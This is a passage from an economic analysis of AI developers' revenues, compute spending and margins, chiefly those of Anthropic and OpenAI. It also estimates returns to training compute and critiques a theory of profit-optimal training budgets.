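| Revenue | 16.3 |
| Serving paying customers | −2.4 |
| Partner fees and marketing | about −3.1 |
| Research and development | about −9.7 |
| Everything else | about −1.8 |
| Operating result | −0.7 |

The first two amounts come from Tom's Hardware, which also calculates that 66 per cent of revenue was left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. The research figure is derived from OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), which calculates that the gross margin (the share of revenue left after serving costs) falls from 85 to 55.5 per cent if half of research and development is counted as a cost of serving customers. The operating loss is from The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), which explains that the much larger net loss of $80.7 billion was mostly an accounting charge. The charge arose because Anthropic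 had issued notes that investors can convert into shares, and the value of those notes rose with the value of the company.

Serving customers is now very profitable for Anthropic. Its gross margin was minus 94 per cent in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025). The margin rose to 12 per cent in the first half of 2025 and 85 per cent a year later, already above the 77 per cent the company had projected for 2028. Over that last year, revenue grew fourteenfold and serving costs only 2.3-fold. Tom's Hardware suspects that a chip shortage contributed to this, since Anthropic can't spend money on serving customers it has no capacity for.

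OnlyCFO warns against comparing this margin with those of ordinary software companies, which can sell a product for years after developing it. Models released in the previous six months brought in more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Most of that revenue would probably not last long if Anthropic stopped developing models, so some of its research spending is a cost of keeping its existing sales. Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO* cites unnamed people familiar with the matter for a stricter measure, a margin of a little over 40 per cent after subtracting all computing and infrastructure costs, including research.

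### Does each model pay for itself?

Amodei has argued that a developer can lose more money every year even though each of its models is profitable. In his example, a company trains a model for $100 million in 2023, and the model earns $200 million in 2024. In 2024 the company trains a second model for $1 billion. That model earns $2 billion in 2025, but the company spends $10 billion that year on the next one. The last row of the table adds a year in which training costs stop growing.

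| Year | Revenue from the previous year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |
| 2026 | $20 billion | $10 billion | +$10 billion |

Every model earns twice what it cost, but the company's losses grow because it pays for a much larger model before that model brings in revenue. In general, if each model earns r times its cost a year later and training costs grow by a factor of g each year, the company loses money whenever g is greater than r.

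The example assumes that revenue rises in proportion to the cost of training, an exponent of 1. With an exponent of 0.9, each tenfold increase in cost raises revenue only 7.9-fold. The first model would still earn twice its cost, but the second would earn 1.6 times, the third 1.3 times, and the fourth would only break even. Losses in the early years are similar in both cases, so an investor can't tell from a developer's losses which exponent applies.

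The answer also depends on what counts as the cost of a model. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If final training runs took about a tenth of that, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, they cost about $0.6 billion. In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue minus the costs of serving, partner fees and marketing would have covered that amount in about a week. But final runs depend on earlier experiments, including failed ones, so the fairer test is whether models earn back all the research spending.

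Anthropic passes that test in its recent accounts. It spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025, according to reporting quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In the first half of 2026, it had about $10.8 billion left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, which is more than it spent on computing in all of 2025. It still made an operating loss because research spending had grown about fivefold in a year, which is the pattern in Amodei's example.

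The short life of models doesn't change the result. Models less than six months old brought in at least $13.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If 66 per cent of that was again left over, they contributed about $9 billion in three months, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on research and development in the previous six months.

Epoch AI's result for OpenAI's GPT-5 was less favourable. It estimates that OpenAI's gross profit during GPT-5's few months as its main model did not cover the company's research and development spending in the four months before the launch. A model that is the main one so briefly has to earn a lot quickly, and whether it does depends partly on how fast the whole business is growing. Anthropic's models look like excellent investments because it compares last year's research spending with this year's much larger revenue. If its sales had only doubled in a year,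 the same spending would have looked like a poor investment.

Anthropic's third-quarter results suggest that its margin is fragile. It made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter but lost $567 million in the third, as CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports from an amended prospectus. The main reasons were $5 billion of computing capacity rented on short contracts, at much higher prices than on long ones, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for its donation programme. Revenue per dollar spent on computing and infrastructure fell from $2.08 to about $1.72. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had also become weaker in practice relative to its rivals'. If so, a small loss of relative quality slowed its growth even though its models were improving.

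A developer can avoid expensive short contracts by reserving capacity years ahead, but then it has to pay whether or not customers come. Anthropic has signed contracts worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, and $69.8 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, though its cash and short-term investments of about $132 billion could cover a shortfall for a while. By contrast, Muppidi and Hirsch note in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that many of its customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time, and that five customers provide about a quarter of its revenue.

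## What the record of revenue and compute shows

Anthropic's customers spent 13 times as much in the first nine months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025, while the company's computing costs rose only about 4.3-fold. This compares computing costs directly with revenue, so it doesn't require putting a value on a point of quality. However, many other things changed over the same period.

### The revenue series

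Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, amended it on 2 November and priced its shares on 18 November. American prospectuses must contain audited annual accounts, though Anthropic's interim accounts for 2026 are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). OpenAI has delayed its listing until 2027, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026), so most of its figures come from executives, leaks and press reports.

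The table gives revenue in billions of dollars. A stands for audited accounts, U for unaudited accounts in the prospectus, C for other company statements, and P for press reports and outside estimates. Run rates are from the end of the period or the nearest date with a figure.

| Period | OpenAI run rate | OpenAI revenue | Anthropic run rate | Anthropic revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 (C) | – | 0.09 (P) | 0.041 (A) |
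| 2024 | 6 (C) | – | 1 (P) | 0.386 (A) |
| 2025 | over 20 (C) | 13.07 (A, leaked) | 9 (P) | 4.585 (A) |
| Q1 2026 | – | 5.7 (P) | 30 (P) | 4.73 (U) |
| Q2 2026 | 40 (P) | 6.7 (P) | 47 (P) | 11.56 (U) |
| Q3 2026 | 50 (P) | 10 (P) | 71 (C) | 16.96 (U) |
| Latest | 50, end of November (P) | – | 81, end of October (C) | – |

OpenAI's run rates up to 2025 come from *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* by its chief financial officer, Friar (2026). Those for the first half of 2026 come from the research firm Sacra, and the latest is from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). OpenAI's leaked revenue for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, is from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic's annual revenue is from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue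 surge* (2026). Its run rates up to May 2026 are from InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* (2026), and later ones are from Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

When a company grows this fast, its run rate is far above its revenue over the past year. OpenAI ended 2025 with a run rate of more than $20 billion, but its 2025 revenue was $13 billion. Comparing a run rate with an earlier year's revenue therefore overstates growth. For example, Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 was 23 times its 2024 revenue, while either measure on its own grew 9- to 12-fold.

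Run rates also depend on what a company counts. Press reports in September 2026 put OpenAI's at about $70 billion. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that the figure later came down to $50 billion, partly because of different accounting.

The two companies also count sales through cloud providers differently. Anthropic counts the full amount the customer pays, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales, as *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains. This makes Anthropic's revenue look larger, but it has little effect on the growth rate. Even if Anthropic had deducted all its partner fees and marketing from revenue in the first half of 2026 but nothing a year earlier, its revenue would have grown more than elevenfold instead of fourteenfold.

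### OpenAI's own comparison

Friar compares OpenAI's run rate with its available computing capacity, measured in gigawatts of electrical power. The last column divides one by the other.

| Year | Capacity | Run rate | Run rate per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

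Over the two years, revenue grew tenfold and capacity 9.5-fold, which gives an elasticity of

ln 10 / ln 9.5 = 2.303 / 2.251 = 1.02

Friar concludes that the company's ability to serve customers "directly tracks available compute", and that more compute would have brought in revenue faster. But three rounded data points can't show whether the elasticity is above or below 1. A capacity reported as 0.2 gigawatts could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, and this alone would move the estimate between 0.91 and 1.14.

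Gigawatts also understate the growth in compute, because newer chips do more computation with the same power. If computation per watt improved by 30 per cent a year, for example, OpenAI's compute would have grown about 16-fold and the elasticity would fall to 0.83. But gigawatts may be the better measure for an investor, who pays for buildings and electricity as well as computation.

### Revenue against training compute

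OpenAI's capacity covers everything the company does, including serving users. To estimate the return to training compute, one can compare revenue with the fivefold yearly growth in frontier training runs. OpenAI's run rate has roughly tripled each year since 2023, which gives

ln 3 / ln 5 = 0.68

while Anthropic's has grown about tenfold a year, which gives

ln 10 / ln 5 = 1.43

Applying the same training trend to both companies gives clearly diminishing returns for OpenAI and clearly superlinear returns for Anthropic. But fivefold growth is an industry trend, and neither company has published how much compute its own training runs used. If Anthropic's training compute grew faster than the industry's as it caught up with OpenAI, its figure of 1.43 is too high.

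Both estimates also include the contribution of better algorithms in the return to training compute. The next table compares the same revenue growth with growth in effective compute. Fivefold growth in training compute becomes tenfold growth in effective compute if algorithmic efficiency doubles each year, and fifteenfold if it triples.

| Revenue growth per year | Training compute, 5 times a year | Effective compute, 10 times a year | Effective compute, 15 times a year |
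|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times (OpenAI) | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 10 times (Anthropic) | 1.43 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Both figures are valid, but they measure different things. The effective-compute figure estimates the gain from a larger training run alone. The training-compute figure shows the past gain from larger runs and better methods together, so it is a guide to the returns on future spending only if algorithms keep improving at the same rate relative to compute.

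The choice of years matters as much. Sacra puts OpenAI's run rate at $200 million in 2022, which means the run rate grew tenfold in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT. Calculated from that year alone, OpenAI's elasticity with respect to training compute would have been 1.43, the same as Anthropic's later figure. The elasticity then fell by half without any known change in the scaling laws.

A small starting point explains some of Anthropic's growth too, but not all of it. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and grew nearly eightfold in the next nine months. OpenAI's run rate roughly tripled in a year from a lower starting point, $6 billion in 2024.

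### Revenue and the capabilities index

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, fitted an exponential curve to the leading developer's annualised revenue as a function of its ECI score. It found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points, which corresponds to a k of 0.154. If 15 points also take ten times the effective compute, the elasticity is 1.0 and returns exactly keep pace with compute.

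That result depends on the ECI slope, which is uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year and the true slope is closer to 4 points per e-fold than to 6.5, the same relation between revenue and quality gives an elasticity of only about 0.6.

The revenue evidence is also less certain than it looks. In Epoch AI's published data, OpenAI's o1 had the highest score at the end of 2024, at 142.7. By September 2026 the highest score was 166, about 23 points higher. The next table compares this gain with growth in run rates between the end of 2024 and the end of September 2026, using the slope of 15 points per tenfold increase in effective compute.

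| Whose revenue | Growth over 23 points | Growth per 15 points | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8.3 times | 3.9 times | 0.59 |
| The larger of the two at each date | 11.8 times | 4.9 times | 0.69 |
| Both companies together | 17 times | 6.3 times | 0.80 |
| Anthropic | 71 times | 15.5 times | 1.19 |

Revenue at the larger company grew about fivefold per 15 points in this period, half the rate that the AI Futures Project reports. Including earlier years would make the fitted curve steeper, because OpenAI's revenue grew so fast in 2023.

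The AI Futures Project expects the relation to weaken. It notes that its curve leaves out changes in profit margins and in the share of compute that serves customers, and that revenue may not be exponential in ECI even if those stay fixed. For its forecasts, it assumes that the leading company's revenue is currently growing five- to sevenfold a year while ECI rises 15 points a year, which implies an elasticity of 0.70 to 0.85.

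### Anthropic's spending quarter by quarter

Anthropic's prospectus makes it possible to compare revenue and compute spending within one company. Parekh (2026) calculates in *AI*, a newsletter post about the filing, that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. The figures for the other quarters are derived from reported totals and growth rates. The last column gives the elasticity implied by the change since the previous quarter.

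| Quarter | Revenue, $ billion | Compute cost, $ billion | Revenue per dollar of compute | Elasticity since previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.38 | 0.94 | $0.40 | – |
| Q2 2025 | 0.79 | 1.39 | $0.57 | 1.9 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 2.05 | $0.68 | 1.4 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.04 | about 2.9 | $0.70 | 1.1 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 3.40 | $1.39 | about 5.5 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 5.55 | $2.08 | 1.8 |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | $1.72 | 0.7 |

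Over the whole period, revenue grew 45-fold and compute costs grew about 10.5-fold, an elasticity of 1.6. This is the best evidence for superlinear returns in the companies' accounts. The figures come from a single source with consistent definitions, and revenue grew faster than compute costs in every quarter but the last.

But the quarterly elasticities are too erratic to describe a stable relationship. In early 2026, revenue more than doubled while compute costs rose by about 16 per cent. It isn't plausible that the extra compute caused all that growth. Parekh attributes Anthropic's growth to Claude Code and Claude Cowork, its agents for programming and office work.

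Some of the compute behind a quarter's sales was bought in earlier quarters to train the models being sold. Comparing revenue with compute costs from two quarters earlier raises the elasticity for the year to the third quarter of 2026 from 1.6 to about 2.0. The delay between training and sales varies by model, so it isn't clear which lag is right.

The third-quarter figure of 0.7 is particularly sensitive to prices. If the $5 billion of short-term compute cost twice as much per unit as Anthropic's usual capacity, and the company had rented none in the previous quarter, then the amount of compute grew by only a third, and the elasticity with respect to compute itself was about 1.35. Dollars are still the right measure for judging whether the investment paid off, since Anthropic had to pay the higher price.

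The elasticity also depends on which compute costs are counted. In the year to the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold while the cost of serving customers grew 2.3-fold. The elasticity of revenue was therefore about 3.2 with respect to serving costs, but just under 2 with respect to all compute costs. None of these figures isolates the return to a better model, because Anthropic can also increase revenue by serving more customers per chip, charging more or moving chips from research to serving customers.

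### Growth that compute didn't cause

Any two quantities that grow exponentially will give a steady elasticity, even if neither affects the other. Businesses would have kept adopting AI for some years after ChatGPT even if models had stopped improving, as they learned what the technology could do and adapted their work to it. Suppose that this alone would have doubled OpenAI's revenue each year. Of the tenfold growth between 2023 and 2025, adoption then explains a factor of 4 and compute at most 2.5. OpenAI's elasticity falls from 1.02 to

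ln 2.5 / ln 9.5 = 0.41

If adoption alone would have raised revenue by 50 per cent a year, the elasticity is 0.66. No one has measured how fast revenue would have grown if the models had not changed, so this uncertainty is larger than any in the compute figures.

Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 per cent, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. Total revenue over the previous twelve months had grown about thirteenfold. If the two figures are comparable, roughly two thirds of the increase came from existing customers rather than new ones. But those customers may have been extending the same tools to more employees, which they could have done without better models.

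The effect of new products is harder to separate from that of compute. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 2026, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) describes the results so far as unclear. OpenAI said in August that advertising was heading for $1 billion a year, about 2 per cent of the company's later run rate. Coding agents matter much more. They needed models good enough to work on their own for a while, so some of the revenue from Claude Code is a return to better models. But a well-designed product also earns more from the same model, so compute explains only part of that revenue.

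OpenAI's recent growth has similar causes. Its third-quarter revenue rose nearly 50 per cent, which The Straits Times attributes to new models, price cuts and agents. The number of paying ChatGPT customers rose only slightly, to about 100 million, so most of the increase must have come from other sources. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* points to demand for the newer models and for products sold to businesses.

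### Revenue taken from rivals

A developer's revenue can also grow at a competitor's expense, which raises the developer's elasticity and lowers the competitor's. Adding the two companies' revenues together removes this effect. Their combined run rate rose 4.1-fold, from about $7 billion at the end of 2024 to $29 billion a year later. With training compute growing fivefold, this gives an elasticity of 0.88, between the companies' separate figures of 0.68 and 1.43.

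The combined figure is a better estimate for the industry than either company's own, but it adds revenue that the companies count differently and leaves out Google and the other developers. It may also understate the return to a single company, so each company may have a reason to spend more than the industry's returns would justify.

Market shares are still changing quickly. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra accounted for about 13 per cent of the business spending on AI tracked by the expense platform Ramp, and Anthropic's Claude Fable for about 8 per cent, according to Khaleej Times. Over the next month, Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion. OpenAI's run rate was the same at the end of November as at the end of September, and EconoTimes reports that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below its own projections. A study that used only OpenAI's third-quarter data would have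 found that the company's growth was accelerating.

### When chips limit sales

If a developer has more demand than it can serve, its revenue rises with its compute almost automatically. An airline that fills every seat at a fixed price doubles its revenue when it doubles its fleet, so the elasticity of its revenue with respect to fleet size is 1. That elasticity doesn't show whether better aircraft would attract more passengers. OpenAI's steady revenue of $10 billion per gigawatt fits this explanation well, and Friar describes compute as the scarcest resource in AI.

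Anthropic has the same shortage, but a limit on the number of chips can't by itself explain why its revenue per dollar of compute rose fivefold between early 2025 and mid-2026. CNN Chile reports that the company manages its chips as a single pool and assigns them where they are most productive. A better model lets it earn more from each chip that serves customers, and high demand gives it a reason to move chips from research to serving customers.

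A chip shortage can also hide the value of a better model. If every chip is in use and prices don't change, a better model leads to longer queues or stricter usage limits instead of more revenue. Revenue rises when new chips arrive, and the increase then appears in the data to come from the added capacity.

Revenue also affects compute. Friar describes a cycle in which better models bring in revenue, which pays for more compute, and says OpenAI commits capital in stages as demand appears. A company that expects its sales to triple will order about three times as much capacity, so sales and capacity will grow together even if the extra capacity has little effect on sales. A regression of revenue on compute would mix the effect of compute on sales with the effect of expected sales on orders for compute.

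### What would identify the effect

Researchers could use model releases to separate the effect of quality on revenue from general growth, because adoption changes gradually while a release happens on a single day. With daily revenue data, they could compare each customer's spending just before and after a release, relative to the earlier trend. To match the break-even rate, at which value doubles every 4.5 ECI points, a model 3 points better than its predecessor would have to raise revenue about 59 per cent above that trend, with prices and capacity unchanged. The comparison should also include rival developers' sales, so that spending moved from one developer to another doesn't count as new revenue.

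Real releases are messier than this. Frontier models often arrive only weeks apart, so their effects overlap, and large customers may take months to change their systems. Developers also tend to change prices and launch new products when they release a model.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in late September 2026. Mowshowitz had blamed the company's slower third quarter partly on weaker models, and expected Opus 5.5 to restore growth. Anthropic's run rate had been growing by about 11 per cent a month since late May, and in October it grew by 14 per cent. The faster growth could have come from better model quality, customers leaving OpenAI, or additional short-term compute, which Anthropic was still expanding. Rounded monthly totals from one company are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

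Fradkin's work on new models at OpenRouter comes closest to a proper study of releases, but it measured use on one marketplace, where customers can switch models very easily, and didn't estimate how a developer's total revenue responds to quality. Zhu's estimates suggest that higher prices per token explain less than a doubling of revenue per 15 ECI points, so most of the tenfold growth that the AI Futures Project observed must have come from selling more tokens. It is still unknown how many of those extra sales were due to better models.

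Delays in building data centres would help measure the effect of compute capacity on revenue. If a power connection or a partner's financing falls through for reasons unrelated to demand, the developer has less compute than it planned, and the shortfall in revenue shows what the missing chips would have earned. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its partners' capacity may arrive late or not at all if financing becomes scarce. Such a delay would mainly show the return to inference compute, unless the developer cut its training runs in response.

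To estimate the return to training, researchers need to know how developers divide their compute. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve and how research spending divides between staff, data, experiments and the use of AI models in research. Quarterly figures for the compute used in final training runs and in serving customers would be just as useful, because researchers could then check whether a developer's revenue rises after large training runs or mainly when it adds chips to serve customers.

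## How much a profit-seeking developer should spend on training

The accounts show what developers have spent on training and research, but not whether a larger or smaller budget would have earned them more. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Hao and Merrill (2026) work out the budget that would maximise profit. They combine a scaling law with the standard economic theory of a firm, then compare the result with how fast training runs have grown. They assume the developer has no rivals and sells tokens from a single model.

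### Customers, quality and costs

In the theory, each potential customer needs a model of at least some minimum quality and buys nothing below it. As quality q rises, the model passes more customers' thresholds. Hao and Merrill assume that the number of customers with a threshold near q is proportional to 1/q^(1+γ). The parameter γ (gamma) therefore controls how quickly better models run out of new customers. Adding up everyone whose threshold the model has passed gives

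f(q) = (1 − q^(−γ)) / γ

which becomes ln q when γ is 0. Demand begins at a quality of 1.

| Quality q | f(q) if γ = 1 | f(q) if γ = 0 | f(q) if γ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 2.30 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 4.61 | 99 |

When γ is 1, a model of quality 10 reaches 90 per cent of all potential customers. When γ is 0, each doubling of quality brings in the same number of new customers, and when γ is −1, each extra point of quality brings in the same number. Hao and Merrill don't consider values of γ below −1, so in their theory demand never grows faster than quality.

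The highest price a token can fetch is proportional to f(q), and the price falls as the developer sells more tokens, t:

p = ωf(q) − δt

The constants ω and δ set the size of the market and how quickly the price falls. Quality depends on the number of parameters n and the number of training tokens d:

q = min(an^α, bd^β)

Only the smaller term counts, so extra parameters are useless without extra data, and vice versa. This simplifies the Chinchilla law, in which more of one input can make up for a small shortage of the other. Both exponents are about 0.3. The factors a and b rise when better methods get more out of each parameter and each token.

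Training takes 6nd FLOP and generating a token takes 2n. If a dollar buys H FLOP,

profit = ωf(q)t − δt² − (6nd + 2nt)/H

For any given model, the most profitable number of tokens to sell is t = (ωf(q) − 2n/H)/2δ. Substituting this into the profit equation leaves

profit = (ωf(q) − 2n/H)²/4δ − 6nd/H

The first term is operating profit, which here means revenue minus the cost of serving customers, and the second is the training bill. The developer should make its model larger until a further increase would add as much to the training bill as to operating profit.

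### Hao and Merrill's results

Hao and Merrill derive upper limits on how fast the best training budget can grow as hardware and methods improve, but they don't solve for the budget exactly. If γ is 0, the budget grows at most in proportion to hardware efficiency, H. If γ is −1, it grows at most as H^1.86, so doubling H could raise it as much as 3.6-fold.

Hao and Merrill then use Epoch AI's estimates that hardware efficiency grows 1.37-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. With these estimates, the best budget can grow at most 4.11-fold a year if γ is 0 and 7.59-fold if γ is −1. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year. They conclude that this is too fast to be profitable if γ is 0, which they consider a reasonable but very uncertain default. It could be profitable if γ is about −0.77 or lower, meaning that demand rises almost in proportion to quality. If hardware stopped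 improving, the limits would fall to threefold and 4.66-fold, and fivefold growth would be too fast in both cases.

The answer changes if the developer has already used all the available text, D tokens. Quality then cannot rise above bD^β, and the developer should build the smallest model that reaches it. That model takes a fixed amount of compute to train, which costs less as chips improve. If α and β are equal, the best budget is proportional to D²/H. Doubling the data would quadruple the budget, while hardware progress at its current rate would cut it by 27 per cent a year. Increasing spending would be a mistake unless the developer found more data or learned to use its data better.

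This result is much too strong because it assumes that parameters can't replace data at all. Under the Chinchilla law, a developer with a fixed amount of text can still improve its model by making it larger, although even an infinitely large model would eliminate only about 45 per cent of the removable loss. Developers can also use compute to generate data. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes models that learn by playing against themselves or from text written by other models, and cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of GPT-5's training data would be synthetic.

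### Checking the comparison

Hao and Merrill's limits apply to dollars, but the fivefold trend is in FLOP. Since a dollar buys 1.37 times as much computation each year, fivefold growth in FLOP requires spending to grow only 5/1.37, or 3.65-fold. Direct estimates of spending growth are lower. Korinek and Vipra cite 3.09-fold a year, and *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites 2.4-fold. All three figures are below 4.11, the published limit when γ is 0, so a comparison in dollars doesn't show that spending is growing too fast in that case. If hardware stops improving, the fivefold trend can be compared with the limit directly, because spending would then have to grow as fast as FLOP.

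Hao and Merrill's calculation also contains an arithmetic error. With their stated inputs, the formula for a γ of −1 gives about 8.6, not 7.59. If hardware stays constant, it gives 4.8, not 4.66.

A larger problem is that Hao and Merrill misapply Epoch AI's estimate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given quality falls threefold each year. In Hao and Merrill's theory, reaching quality q takes 6(q/a)^(1/α)(q/b)^(1/β) FLOP. With α and β both at 0.3, the compute needed falls threefold when the product ab rises by a factor of 3^0.3, or about 1.39. Hao and Merrill instead let ab rise threefold each year, which would cut the compute needed about 39-fold. Correcting this lowers the limits to 1.9 for a γ of 0 and 2.9 for a γ of −1, so spending growth of 3.65-fold is too fast in both cases. The correction therefore restores Hao and Merrill's original conclusion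 and strengthens it.

The proof also has a gap, because when γ is not 0, the final step works only if γ is positive, but the comparison depends on negative values. Solving directly for the best budget avoids this problem and shows how loose the limits are.

### The exact optimum

Hao and Merrill did not publish the calculations below, but they come from the same equations. The calculations leave out the cost of serving customers, which becomes small relative to the price as the model improves along the optimal path.

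Take a negative γ, whose size without the minus sign is |γ|. At high quality, price and sales each grow as q^|γ|, so revenue grows as q^(2|γ|). Quality grows as effective training compute Z to the power α/2. Therefore

revenue ∝ Z^ε, with ε = α|γ|

Since α is about 0.3 and |γ| is at most 1, the elasticity ε is at most about 0.3, so ten times the training compute at most doubles revenue. The theory excludes superlinear returns by assumption, so it can't be used to test Altman's claim that value grows super-exponentially with intelligence. Hao and Merrill acknowledge that a reader who expects AI to be exceptionally transformative might choose a γ below −1. Returns would become linear at a γ of about −3.3.

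The earlier paper *Will we run out of data?* (2022) makes almost the opposite assumption. It treats demand as rising with some power of quality, calculates that this power must exceed about 7 for profit to keep rising with training compute, and assumes that profit does keep rising. In Hao and Merrill's theory, revenue rises at most as the square of quality. Neither paper estimated the power from sales data.

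The best budget follows from ε. If the developer spends T dollars on training, and A is algorithmic efficiency, effective compute is T × H × A. Profit is highest when one more dollar of training adds exactly one dollar of operating profit, which happens when

T = ε × operating profit

A developer in Hao and Merrill's theory should therefore spend at most about 30 per cent of its operating profit on training. As hardware and algorithms improve, that budget grows as

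T ∝ (H × A)^(ε/(1−ε))

Suppose that ε is 0.3 and that $1 billion of training would bring in $5 billion of operating profit. The best budget is then about $1.8 billion, which raises operating profit to $5.9 billion. A year later, each dollar buys 4.11 times (1.37 × 3) as much effective compute, so the best budget rises to $3.3 billion and operating profit to $10.9 billion. Spending grows because effective compute is getting cheaper, even though its returns diminish steeply.

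| Calculation of yearly growth in the best budget | γ = 0 | γ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Published upper limit | 4.11 times | 7.59 times |
| With the arithmetic corrected | 4.11 times | 8.6 times |
| With algorithmic progress also corrected | 1.9 times | 2.9 times |
| Exact optimum | 1.1 times and falling | 1.8 times |

The γ = 0 column shows why an upper limit can mislead. A developer that spent more on training than it earned in operating profit would do better not to train at all, so spending can't outgrow operating profit for long. When demand is logarithmic, operating profit is proportional to the square of ln q, and the best budget is proportional to ln q, which rises only linearly if quality grows exponentially. For a model with ten times the quality at which demand begins, the best budget is about 13 per cent of operating profit. The best budget grows by about 10 per cent in the first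 year and by a smaller percentage each year after that. Spending that grew 4.11-fold a year would soon exceed everything the developer earned.

### What elasticity would justify the spending?

The formula for T also works outside the range that Hao and Merrill allow. The table uses the same 4.11-fold yearly growth in effective compute per dollar.

| Elasticity ε | Best budget, share of operating profit | Yearly growth in the best budget |
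|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.2 times |
| 0.3 | 30% | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | 50% | 4.1 times |
| 0.6 | 60% | 8.3 times |
| 0.8 | 80% | about 285 times |
| 1 or more | no finite optimum | – |

Spending growth of 3.65-fold a year is optimal only if ε is about 0.48, which corresponds to a γ of −1.6. The lower estimates of spending growth, 2.4-fold and 3.09-fold, require an ε of 0.38 and 0.44 respectively. When ε is 0.48, doubling effective compute raises revenue by about 40 per cent. Developers can therefore have good reason to increase their budgets exponentially even if returns are clearly diminishing, so fast growth in spending is not evidence of superlinear returns.

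OpenAI's revenue growth since 2023 implies an elasticity with respect to effective compute of 0.41 to 0.48, almost exactly the range required. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimate attributes all of the growth to compute. Growing adoption can justify the same spending at a lower elasticity. If operating profit would have risen by about 60 per cent a year without any improvement in models, budgets growing 3.65-fold a year would be optimal even at an elasticity of 0.3.

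Anthropic's revenue implies a much higher elasticity, between 0.85 and 1. Near 1, the formula gives implausibly fast growth. At 1 or above, a larger run is always more profitable once the developer is big enough to make money, so its budget would depend on how many chips it could buy and how much money it could raise. Hao and Merrill's theory therefore gives a finite budget only if returns diminish.

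The shares in the table are hard to compare with real accounts because Hao and Merrill's training bill covers a single run, and a developer cannot produce that run without the experiments before it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 90 per cent of what it had left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing on research and development. It spent at least 55 per cent on compute for training, research and internal use, and perhaps only 5 or 6 per cent on final training runs.

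Their theory also assumes no delay between training a model and selling it. A developer whose operating profit will triple before its next model reaches customers should base its training budget on that later profit. At an ε of 0.3, it would spend 90 per cent of its current operating profit. Heavy spending relative to current income could therefore reflect either high returns or an expectation of fast growth, and that expectation might be wrong.

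### Rivals and sunk costs

A monopolist compares a better model with its own older one, but a developer with rivals also has to consider the customers it would lose if it didn't improve its model. The economist John Sutton developed a general theory of this kind of competition in his 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, which compares twenty food and drink markets in six countries. A sunk cost is one that a firm can't recover if it leaves the market. Some sunk costs, such as the cost of a basic factory, depend on technology. Others are endogenous, meaning that firms choose how much to spend to make customers want their product. Sutton's main example was advertising, and training an AI model also fits the description well.

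In the model in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011), a market of size S supports √(S/σ) firms if each pays the same fixed entry cost σ, so a market four times as large supports twice as many. If firms can also spend money to raise quality, this holds only up to a critical market size. Beyond it, they compete by spending more on quality, which makes entry more expensive. In the paper's numerical example, the number of firms peaks at just over three and then slowly falls as the market grows. Customers still gain, because quality rises faster than price.

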